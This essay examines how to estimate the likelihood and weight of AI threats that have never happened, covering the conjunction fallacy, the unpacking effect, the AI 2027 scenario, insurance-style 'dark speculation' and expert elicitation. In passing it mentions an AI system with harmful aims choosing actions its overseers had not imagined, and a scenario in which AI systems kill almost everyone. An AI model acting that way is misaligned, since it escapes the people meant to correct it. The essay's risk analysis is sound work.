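The probability of a scenario with several steps is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on. To use invented numbers, suppose someone writes out the AI-made financial crisis in five steps and gives each a 70% chance, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about a 17% chance.

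| Step | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A false story written by AI reaches most of a bank's depositors | 70% | 70% |
| Enough of them believe it to start a run | 70% | 49% |
| The bank fails to calm them in time | 70% | 34% |
| The panic spreads to other large banks | 70% | 24% |
| The government steps in too late | 70% | 17% |

The whole story has only about a one-in-six chance of happening. The condition that the earlier steps have happened matters a great deal, because panic might well spread once a large bank is collapsing but is very unlikely to spread in an ordinary week.

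The 17% is the chance of this one route. Depositors could also panic for another reason connected with AI, so the chance of any AI-caused crisis must be at least 17% and is probably higher.

### Why a plausible cause convinces people

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be more likely than either one of them.

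A group of 245 Canadian students made a similar mistake about floods. On average, they estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman think added detail can make an event seem more likely because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. The first figure is usually higher, and it pulls the estimate up. They tested this by asking students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the age referred to an unrelated man, only 29% chose the combination. So the connection between the details seems to mislead people more than the number of details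 does.

Adding a motive has much the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included the finding that he had killed an employee, while another group's list said he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. On average, the killing ranked higher when the motive was included. In other problems of this kind, a motive raised the estimate when it was reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. A good red cell is supposed to come up with such connections, so its best scenarios may also be the ones whose likelihood readers most overestimate.

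The best-known example is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worried about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. One objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Readers of a threat catalogue also see the detailed entry without a simpler version to compare it with.

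Imagining an outcome may be enough to make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a 1978 paper, he reported that people became more likely to expect the result they had imagined.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply this research to scenarios about military uses of AI. They expect these scenarios to seem more likely when they are more vivid and contain more events, and think frightening scenarios can make planners ignore probability altogether. This is a reasonable inference from the older experiments, but it isn't a measurement of how AI scenarios affect people's judgment.

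The Istanbul result could also mean that the forecasters who saw only the words "suspension of diplomatic relations" gave too low an estimate. The two groups' estimates contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. Poland's government had imposed martial law seven months before the conference, and forecasters who saw only the short description may not have thought of Poland at all. If so, the scenario reminded the other group of a real danger. Relations did survive 1983, but that doesn't help us choose between two probabilities below 1%.

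### Splitting one threat into several

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A description has more or less "support", meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

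support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A)

Suppose that in someone's mind, the idea of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack this year has a support of 2, and the idea of no such attack has a support of 8. The person will put the probability of an attack at 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If someone then replaces "a serious cyberattack" with "an attack on a hospital, a power company, a bank or anything else", and the examples raise the support to 4, the answer becomes 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, although nothing has changed in the world. This is the unpacking effect, which also appeared in the experiment with the four tribes. Unpacking the alternative instead lowers the judged probability of an attack.

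David Mandel (2005) found a large unpacking effect in forecasts of terrorism: splitting an event into parts raised the total probability people gave it. In two experiments, he compared students' estimates for any terrorist attack with their estimates for an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. The last two cover every possible attacker, so they should add up to the first, but on average their sum was 2.4 times as high.

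Expertise doesn't prevent this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for between one and ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

The patient must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the average estimates add up to 164%.

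Wording can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache, and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. They mentioned only sinusitis to half the students, and mentioned four more serious conditions as well to the other half. In the first group, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. A catalogue that lists several frightening versions of one threat could increase spending on it in the same way.

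In research reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Afterwards they tended to give too much probability to too many futures, so their totals came to more than 100%. The exercises had less effect on experts who explained most things with one big theory than on those who drew on many ideas, because the first group easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory. Elsewhere in his research, the more open-minded experts who drew on many ideas were the better forecasters, so a company can't solve the problem by hiring people who are harder to persuade.

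### What people miss on an incomplete list

The opposite error affects threats that are not on the list. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each cause, and their answers had to add up to 100. Some of them saw a tree with three of the main causes missing, but both versions had a branch for "all other problems". The results below come from the researchers' later account in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

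| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Shortened tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

People with the shortened tree should have added the probability of the three missing causes to "all other problems", raising it to 47%. Instead, they gave it 14% and divided most of the rest among the causes still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly, giving "other" 22% when it should have been 44%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

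Doctors do something similar with diagnoses. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital physicians how likely different diagnoses were for a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. The other group saw three more diagnoses, and gave these and "none of the above" a combined chance of 69%. The first group gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a 31% chance, and the second gave it 16%.

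Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main threat to accuracy was which causes came to people's minds. Uncertainty about where a cause belonged sometimes reduced accuracy further.

A catalogue might have entries for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, followed by a line for other threats. If its readers are like the mechanics, they will assign much too little probability to the last line and too much to the three named threats. They may also underestimate the total danger, as people did with the car. Describing the named threats in more detail can raise those estimates further through the unpacking effect, without raising the estimate for unlisted threats.

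The number of entries for a threat may matter more than their length. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that adding detail to a fault tree had only small effects, but people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Companies often choose whether to list cyberattacks as one entry or five for convenience, or because of how many security specialists took part, but the choice could still change how much attention cyberattacks get.

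### Details that lower an estimate

Unpacking may not make novel threats seem more likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski asked 162 British and American students about broad categories, such as whether a little girl who loves stuffed animals hates some types of pets. For some students, the question included an example. A typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") made almost no difference. With an untypical example, such as horses, the average estimate fell from 56% to 45%, although the category was the same. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" seemed less likely than "death from a natural cause".

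People seem to picture the typical members of a category, and an odd example interferes with that. If so, a catalogue that illustrates "AI-related financial disruption" with a bank panic started by chatbots could lead readers to take the whole category less seriously than if it gave no example. However, the students were judging pets and restaurants, so the drop may not be as large for threats.

Small percentages can also make a threat seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) discusses a bias that Karmarkar and Kupor had found in 13 experiments. People told that a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection see the risk as smaller if they are also told that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another and so on. So a catalogue that tells a story about each route to a harm could make the harm seem more likely, while one that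 gives a small percentage for each of the same routes could make it seem less likely.

### The case of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a long scenario called "AI 2027". It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research and are far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

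AI 2027 admits that nobody can predict such events accurately and compares its attempt to the way armed forces play out a war over Taiwan. It says that writing out the whole story brought up questions and connections that would otherwise have been missed. It also aims to make predictions definite enough for people to check later, and invites critics to publish their own. None of these reasons for writing a detailed scenario is evidence that it will come true, and AI 2027 doesn't present them as evidence.

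Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered with the conjunction rule. He supposed that the story needed eight independent events, each with a one in 20 chance, which gives the whole story a chance of about four in 100 billion. The rule is right, but his numbers overstate its effect because the steps aren't independent. An AI system able to do most of a company's research would probably also be good at breaking into computers and persuading people, so the early steps would make the later ones much more likely.

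In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. He gave Trump an even chance of surviving each one, which put his chance of winning at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given him better odds at the later ones. Splitting a scenario into many steps can make almost any outcome seem far less likely than it is if people forget that each step assumes the previous ones have happened.

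The blogger titotal had a different complaint, about the mathematical model behind the dates. After examining its assumptions in detail, titotal thought they had little support, and objected most to people basing life decisions on the model. If that criticism is fair, the model may have made the story more convincing than its evidence justified, just as a vivid detail can.

The date in the title of AI 2027 probably misled some readers too. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates for the arrival of powerful AI were somewhat later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going rather more slowly than in the scenario, and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of that year the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming a few years later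 than its first one had. The authors deserve credit for these revisions, which were possible because the scenario was more detailed than a prediction that powerful AI was coming "soon".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about present harms. This counts against the fear that dramatic scenarios distract people from documented threats, at least among the public. But the headlines were about different subjects, so the study didn't test the effect of describing one threat at greater length.

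### Ways to correct the estimates

People are less likely to rate a detailed description as more common than a general one when they are asked for a count instead of a percentage. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Counting is harder for an event that has never happened, but graders can still imagine 1,000 companies releasing a similar model and ask how many of the releases would lead to the harm.

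Another remedy is to fix the total first. A company could estimate the chance that AI causes any catastrophe of a given size in the next five years, and only then divide it among the entries. The tribe experiment offers indirect evidence for this, because the analysts' answers became more accurate once the researchers had made them add up to 100%. But the people with the shortened car diagram also had to reach exactly 100, and they still gave too much to the causes they could see. A fixed total keeps a catalogue from becoming more alarming with every new entry, but the shares can still be wrong.

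People are much more consistent when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students for the chance that the heart patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. The analysts in the tribe experiment also came close to 100% when they only had to judge whether the man was friendly or hostile. A catalogue's keeper could therefore have one person estimate the chance that a threat occurs and another the chance that it doesn't. If the two figures total much more than 100%, at least one of them needs rechecking. Figures that total 100% may still be wrong, since the students' 21% was higher than the physicians' 14%, which was itself above the published death rate.

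An "other" entry is worth having, but the car experiment shows that leaving it blank does little good. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, although they didn't test this as a remedy. Graders could list several things that belong under "other" before they estimate it. They could also base their starting estimate on past incidents. If three of the last 20 serious incidents matched nothing in the catalogue at the time, 15% would be a more sensible starting point for "other" than whatever is left over after estimating the listed threats.

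Finally, the people who write scenarios should not grade them. Carroll's experiment suggests that a writer who has spent weeks imagining a threat will overestimate its likelihood, and there is also a formal argument for separating the two roles. But reading the finished scenario may also influence independent graders. The design of the Istanbul experiment offers a simple way to check for this. Half the graders would read a one-sentence description of the harm, and the other half would read the full scenario that leads to it. If the second group gives the higher probability, the keeper should show both groups the two estimates and ask whether the scenario reminded its readers of something real or was only well told.

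## How can a threat that has never happened be given a weight?

A threat's weight depends on both how often it is likely to occur and how much harm it would do. If it has never occurred, the people compiling the catalogue have no past cases from which to estimate either.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine the two estimates is to calculate an expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a long period:

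expected loss = λ × ξ

Here λ (lambda) is the number of events per year and ξ (xi) is the average loss per event. An event that happens once a century and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

Insurers normally estimate both numbers from past claims. If a region has had 12 large floods in 60 years, costing $24 billion in total, then λ is 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2 floods a year and ξ is 24 ÷ 12 = $2 billion. The expected loss is 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion a year. This method fails for a threat that has never happened, because its frequency comes out as zero and its average loss as zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The usual formula for the uncertainty in the frequency also gives zero, which wrongly implies that the threat is impossible.

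A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety, especially if the record is short. If events occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Large numbers of people have used AI chatbots for about four years. Even a disaster that happens three times every four years on average would have about a 5% chance of not having happened yet. At the usual 5% significance level, the record therefore rules out only disasters more frequent than that, which hardly anyone predicts.

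Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes what analysts can use when a threat has no track record. Engineers who assessed the first nuclear power stations drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines, which had some parts similar to those in the stations. Analysts can also break a possible disaster into steps and ask experts about the steps they know. For a financial crisis caused by AI, analysts can use past bank panics to estimate how likely extreme losses are once a crisis occurs (ξ), but not how often such crises would occur (λ).

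Paté-Cornell thinks that, even with good data, expected loss is not enough for anyone who worries more about extreme losses than average ones. A harm that costs $0.5 billion every year has the same expected loss as one that costs $50 billion once a century. A government can budget for the yearly harm, while the rare one might bankrupt insurers. She recommends showing how likely losses of different sizes are, and thinks that anyone who leaves out a rare but grave event should say so.

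### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose getting the missing numbers from people. Their procedure, which they call dark speculation, has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to a group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
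3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for harms that have already occurred.
4. The agency combines the expected losses from imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

A story about a threat can suggest a defence even if the estimate of the threat's frequency is poor. The story specifies who acts, what they do and in what order, and ideally includes a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The authorities could respond by watching laboratories for the necessary supplies.

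The underwriters don't write the stories, so they have no stake in them and can give a frightening one a frequency close to zero. This is the formal reason for separating the two roles, and it depends on the underwriters being sceptical enough.

### The terrorism-insurance exercise

The model for this procedure is an exercise in the United States, where the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has asked insurers to estimate what an invented attack would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues open their paper with one of these scenarios, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of day, and the wind speed and direction.

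The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over the data centres, while malicious software they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider. Insurers have to work out what they would owe for damaged buildings, for dead and injured workers, and for businesses across the country that can't operate without the cloud.

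The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives results for three groups of insurers, whose losses in the Ashburn scenario add up to about $14.6 billion. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, produced losses of $1.5 billion. About $12.9 billion of the Ashburn total comes from cyber policies, so the explosion accounts for only a small part. The true cost would be higher, because small insurers did not have to answer and the exercise left out legal liability. Still, the exercise shows how a detailed scenario can be used to estimate the losses from an event that has never happened.

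The exercise is a much weaker precedent for estimating frequency, because the Treasury doesn't ask insurers how often such an attack would happen. The Treasury also decides much of the severity itself. For example, insurers must assume that a quarter of cloud services return after 18 hours and all of them within a week. Insurers add knowledge of their own policies, such as which customers have cover for a cloud failure, but they have no records from which to estimate how often terrorists will seize cargo jets.

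Some computer models estimate frequencies. The Federal Insurance Office uses a tool that simulates cyberattacks thousands of times and estimates the losses to expect at different intervals, such as once in 20 years or once in 1,000 years. For attacks unlike any in the past, these frequencies depend on the assumptions of the tool's designers.

### What an analyst misses by not speculating

Carpenter and colleagues use a formula to compare their procedure with the work of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically. For one imagined threat, the analyst's average error, or bias, is

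bias = (π − 1)λξ

Here, π is the probability that the analyst takes the threat into account anyway, perhaps after reading about it in a newspaper. If the analyst is certain to notice the threat, π is 1 and the bias is zero. If π is less than 1, the bias is negative, so the analyst underestimates the danger. If π is 0, the analyst leaves out the whole expected loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that documented AI threats cost $0.2 billion a year. An imagined threat with a frequency of 0.01 a year and a cost of $50 billion adds $0.5 billion a year, so the true total is $0.7 billion. If an analyst has a 30% chance of noticing the imagined threat, the bias in their estimate is (0.3 − 1) × 0.01 × 50 = −$0.35 billion a year, which means that on average they miss half of the total.

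Suppose the underwriters overstate the frequency tenfold and put it at 0.1. The imagined threat then appears to cost $5 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars a year | Documented threats | Imagined threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Analyst who doesn't speculate (average) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Speculation with the frequency overstated tenfold | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

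The speculators are now wrong by $4.5 billion, about 13 times as much as the analyst who didn't speculate. The formula doesn't show this error because Carpenter and colleagues measure bias against the speculators' own estimate. With the inflated frequency, it gives the other analyst a bias of −$3.5 billion, five times the true total. The more the speculators exaggerate, the more the other analyst seems to be missing.

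In this example, speculation brings the total closer to the truth only if the underwriters' frequency is between 0.3 and 1.7 times the real one, which is a narrow range for something that has never happened. The comparison is somewhat biased against speculation, because it assumes that the other analyst uses the right figures after noticing the threat. It also treats an overestimate as no worse or better than an equally large underestimate, though many people would rather prepare for a false threat than miss a real one.

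### Can the errors cancel out?

Carpenter and colleagues add random mistakes only to the losses in their model. They assume some underwriters guess too high and others too low, so the average is right and only the uncertainty grows. Frequency is much harder to estimate, and they treat mistakes about it separately, as a problem of over-anxious graders.

Errors in frequency are unlikely to cancel out for the strangest threats, because a frequency can't be less than zero, so any error about an impossible threat is an overestimate. Suppose an agency writes 100 stories about impossible events, each with a loss of $50 billion, and cautious underwriters give each one a frequency of one in 1,000 years. Together the stories add 100 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $5 billion a year to the estimate. Each frequency estimate looks modest, but the total is 25 times the cost of the documented threats. The unpacking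 effect may raise it further.

The calculation also treats each story as a separate kind of event. If two stories describe overlapping routes to the same bank panic, adding their losses counts some panics twice.

Another assumption is that catastrophes occur independently of one another. As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, several attacks may follow the discovery of one new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Such links affect the average total loss less than one might expect, because the average losses from each event can still be added together. But they make a very bad year more likely, and two disasters at once may do more harm than the same disasters a decade apart.

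Publishing the stories can also change the risk. Malicious people may learn from them, and Carpenter and colleagues worry that an AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that its overseers hadn't imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, though this would limit how widely people could share and check the estimates.

Graders who are too anxious may overstate the frequency, the loss or both. Carpenter and colleagues consider a "red line event", one so bad that its expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. If both the writers and the underwriters exaggerate, a single story can push the total past the regulator's limit, and an analyst who ignored the story would have done better. Such false alarms are most likely early, when there are few other estimates to dilute the mistake.

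Separating the roles works better if only the writers are anxious. Carpenter and colleagues show that it can then improve the estimate, assuming that the underwriters correct their frequencies more strongly as the stories become more extreme. But their model doesn't explain where this scepticism comes from. Underwriters usually learn from claims that prove them wrong, and an imagined catastrophe would produce no claims. Nobody has shown that underwriters resist a vivid story better than the forecasters in Istanbul did.

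### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Underwriters can also make a threat look too small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound. Anyone using the figure also needs to allow for a mistake in the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

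P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks careful, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If the report is flawed, we think the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This makes the catastrophe about 1,000 times as likely as the report concluded, and almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

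The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the result is only about two in a billion. So if the argument may be flawed, a very small calculated probability isn't enough to safely dismiss the threat, but the possible flaw doesn't by itself make the threat serious.

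The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts can also make serious mistakes even when they know lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to have the force of four to eight million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

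Particle colliders offer a closer parallel to imagined AI threats, because the feared disasters have never happened. Before an American collider opened in 2000, physicists considered whether it could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider opened, two researchers noticed that the analysis had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence because people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found the risk tiny.

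According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the larger collider near Geneva. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number. The collider's published safety case did better by including a series of fallback arguments. If black holes did not evaporate as expected, another argument suggested that they would still be harmless, and observations of old stars gave a further reason to think so. Ord and colleagues agree that independent arguments make an undetected error less dangerous, though they thought the safety case needed more work.

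The correction for possible errors matters only when the calculated probability is very low. Allowing for a one in 100,000 chance of error might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%, a negligible difference. For a threat with a stated chance of 1%, a flaw in the reasoning could mean that the true figure is higher or lower. A company therefore shouldn't raise every number in its catalogue to allow for possible errors.

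### Pascal's mugging

If no probability can fall very close to zero, the ranking starts to depend mainly on the size of the imagined loss. Suppose a catalogue values each life at $10 million. The deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. At a frequency of one in a billion years, the expected loss is $80 million a year, less than the $200 million from the documented threats in the earlier example. At one in a million years, it is $80 billion a year. Allowing for a flaw in one argument could therefore move this threat from the bottom of the list to the top.

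A writer can also count future generations. A trillion lost lives would bring the expected loss back up to $10 billion a year, even at a frequency of one in a billion. For any probability above zero, a large enough loss would outweigh everything else in the catalogue.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet.

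*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take less likely dangers seriously if the possible harm is large enough. It considers Pascal's mugging as an objection and answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a fair defence of studying the main arguments about AI catastrophe, although the probabilities are disputed. It doesn't justify giving weight to catalogue entries that pair a negligible probability with the end of the world.

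Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their argument would forbid people even to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A catalogue could follow this reasoning by requiring every entry to describe a mechanism that makes the harm more likely under one choice than under its alternative. That would exclude bare assertions like the mugger's, but it would exclude fewer scenarios than it once would have, because a language model can now write a mechanism for almost anything.

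Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. A limit is easy to apply, but its effect depends on how finely the catalogue divides its threats. Under Buffon's limit, a threat with a probability of three in 10,000 would be kept as a single entry but ignored if someone split it into five equally likely ones. Grouping related scenarios before applying the limit would avoid this.

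The keeper could instead cap the loss counted for any one threat. The American terrorism-insurance programme does this for financial reasons, and capped the losses it covered in 2025 at $100 billion. A cap stops one entry from swamping the rest, but it also counts human extinction as no worse than a hurricane costly enough to reach the cap. Keeping such threats on a separate list and comparing them mainly with each other would be more informative. The keeper would still have to divide time and money between the two lists, but could make that choice openly instead of letting the largest guess determine it.

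Carpenter and colleagues also reject the mugger's conclusion. They warn against adopting the strictest regulation just because an exercise has produced a horrifying result, and they want any such exercise to consider how people would respond to the disaster. Ranking the entries is a separate question from deciding how much evidence a government should need before it acts.

### Ranges and break-even points

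Much of the trouble comes from giving a single number to a probability nobody knows well. Underwriters could give a range instead. If they think the $50 billion threat might happen between once in ten years and once in 1,000, its expected loss is between $0.05 billion and $5 billion a year. The documented threats cost $0.2 billion a year, which falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't settle which should rank higher.

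The two threats carry equal weight when the imagined one has a frequency of 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years. The underwriters don't need to estimate an exact frequency, because they only have to judge whether the event would happen more often or less often than that, and say how sure they are.

Using the middle of a wide range of frequency estimates can understate the expected loss. Suppose that frequencies of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 seem equally likely for an event that would cause a $50 billion loss. The middle value gives an expected loss of $0.5 billion, but the average, 0.037, gives $1.85 billion. The highest estimate contributes most of the average, so it deserves the closest examination.

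### Asking experts

Organisations often fill gaps in their data through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates and the reasons for them. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions essential and controversial. Some experts don't know the limits of their knowledge, and some slant their answers to get the decision they want. She advises asking each expert only about the parts of a scenario they have experience with. For the bank panic, someone who studies depositors could estimate how many would believe a false story, and a former regulator could estimate how quickly the government would act.

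The experts will probably disagree, and how their answers are combined can matter more than the answers themselves. If one expert gives a threat a 10% chance and another gives it one in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 0.1%, 100 times smaller than the first estimate and 100 times larger than the second. A catalogue should state which average it uses. Such a wide gap between estimates is also a reason to bring the experts together to find out why they disagree.

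Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, developed a method in which experts also answer questions from their field that the organisers can check, and those who do well get more weight. Dark speculation could do something similar by mixing in stories about rare events with known frequencies. If the underwriters overestimated those frequencies tenfold, the agency would have a reason to doubt their other estimates. But an expert who is good at judging ordinary cyberattacks may be poor at judging unprecedented ones, and Ziosi and colleagues say that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI remain underexplored.

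### Modelling AI misuse step by step

Some researchers estimate a threat's harm step by step instead of asking for one overall probability. Ziosi and colleagues summarise this line of work, which includes *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Researchers choose representative scenarios and break each into steps. They estimate the harm that criminals would do without AI, then use AI models' test results to estimate how much AI changes each step. They then combine the steps into an estimate of the total harm.

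Suppose criminals attack 1,000 small firms a year without AI, succeed 10% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage each time they succeed. The baseline is 1,000 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $20 million a year. If AI lets them attack 2,000 firms and raises their success rate to 15%, the total becomes $60 million, of which $40 million is due to AI. Someone who doubts this result can dispute the doubling of attacks and still accept the success rate.

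*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyberattacks and separates AI's effects on the number of attacks, their effectiveness and their targets. It represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor can depend on others. Sampling many possible outcomes from the network gives a spread of losses instead of a single figure. The paper also compares human estimates with those from language models, which could make updates much cheaper, though several models may make the same mistake.

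These models suit AI-assisted intrusion far better than a financial crisis caused by AI. If nobody has ever caused a harm without AI, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement from AI still gives zero. The researchers then have to guess the starting frequency, just as the underwriters do. A model's score on a hacking test is also only indirect evidence of what criminals would achieve with it.

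Another method in Ziosi and colleagues' review relies less on a baseline. Analysts identify the steps that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, and estimate how much AI reduces those requirements. This can show that an attack is getting easier before anyone has tried it, but not how often it will happen.

### Tiers

Many catalogues put threats into tiers such as "low", "moderate" and "critical" instead of giving them numerical scores. This can be more honest than giving a precise figure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The top tier also caps severity, so raising a hypothetical death toll from eight billion to a trillion doesn't change a threat's rating.

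Tiers can hide large differences, though. Suppose a company calls a threat unlikely if its yearly chance is below 1%, and severe if it would cost over $10 billion. A threat with a 0.9% chance of causing a $100 billion loss is rated "unlikely, severe", while one with a 2% chance of causing a $9 billion loss is rated "possible, moderate". A typical risk matrix, a grid that turns likelihood and severity into one rating, might score both as medium. But the first threat's expected loss is $0.9 billion a year, five times the second's $0.18 billion.

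The words used for likelihood also need definitions. If one grader takes "unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another takes it to mean one in a million, their choosing the same word doesn't show that they agree on the probability. Defining each tier by a broad range of probabilities lets graders admit their uncertainty while still making claims that others can check.

### Studying a threat before ranking it

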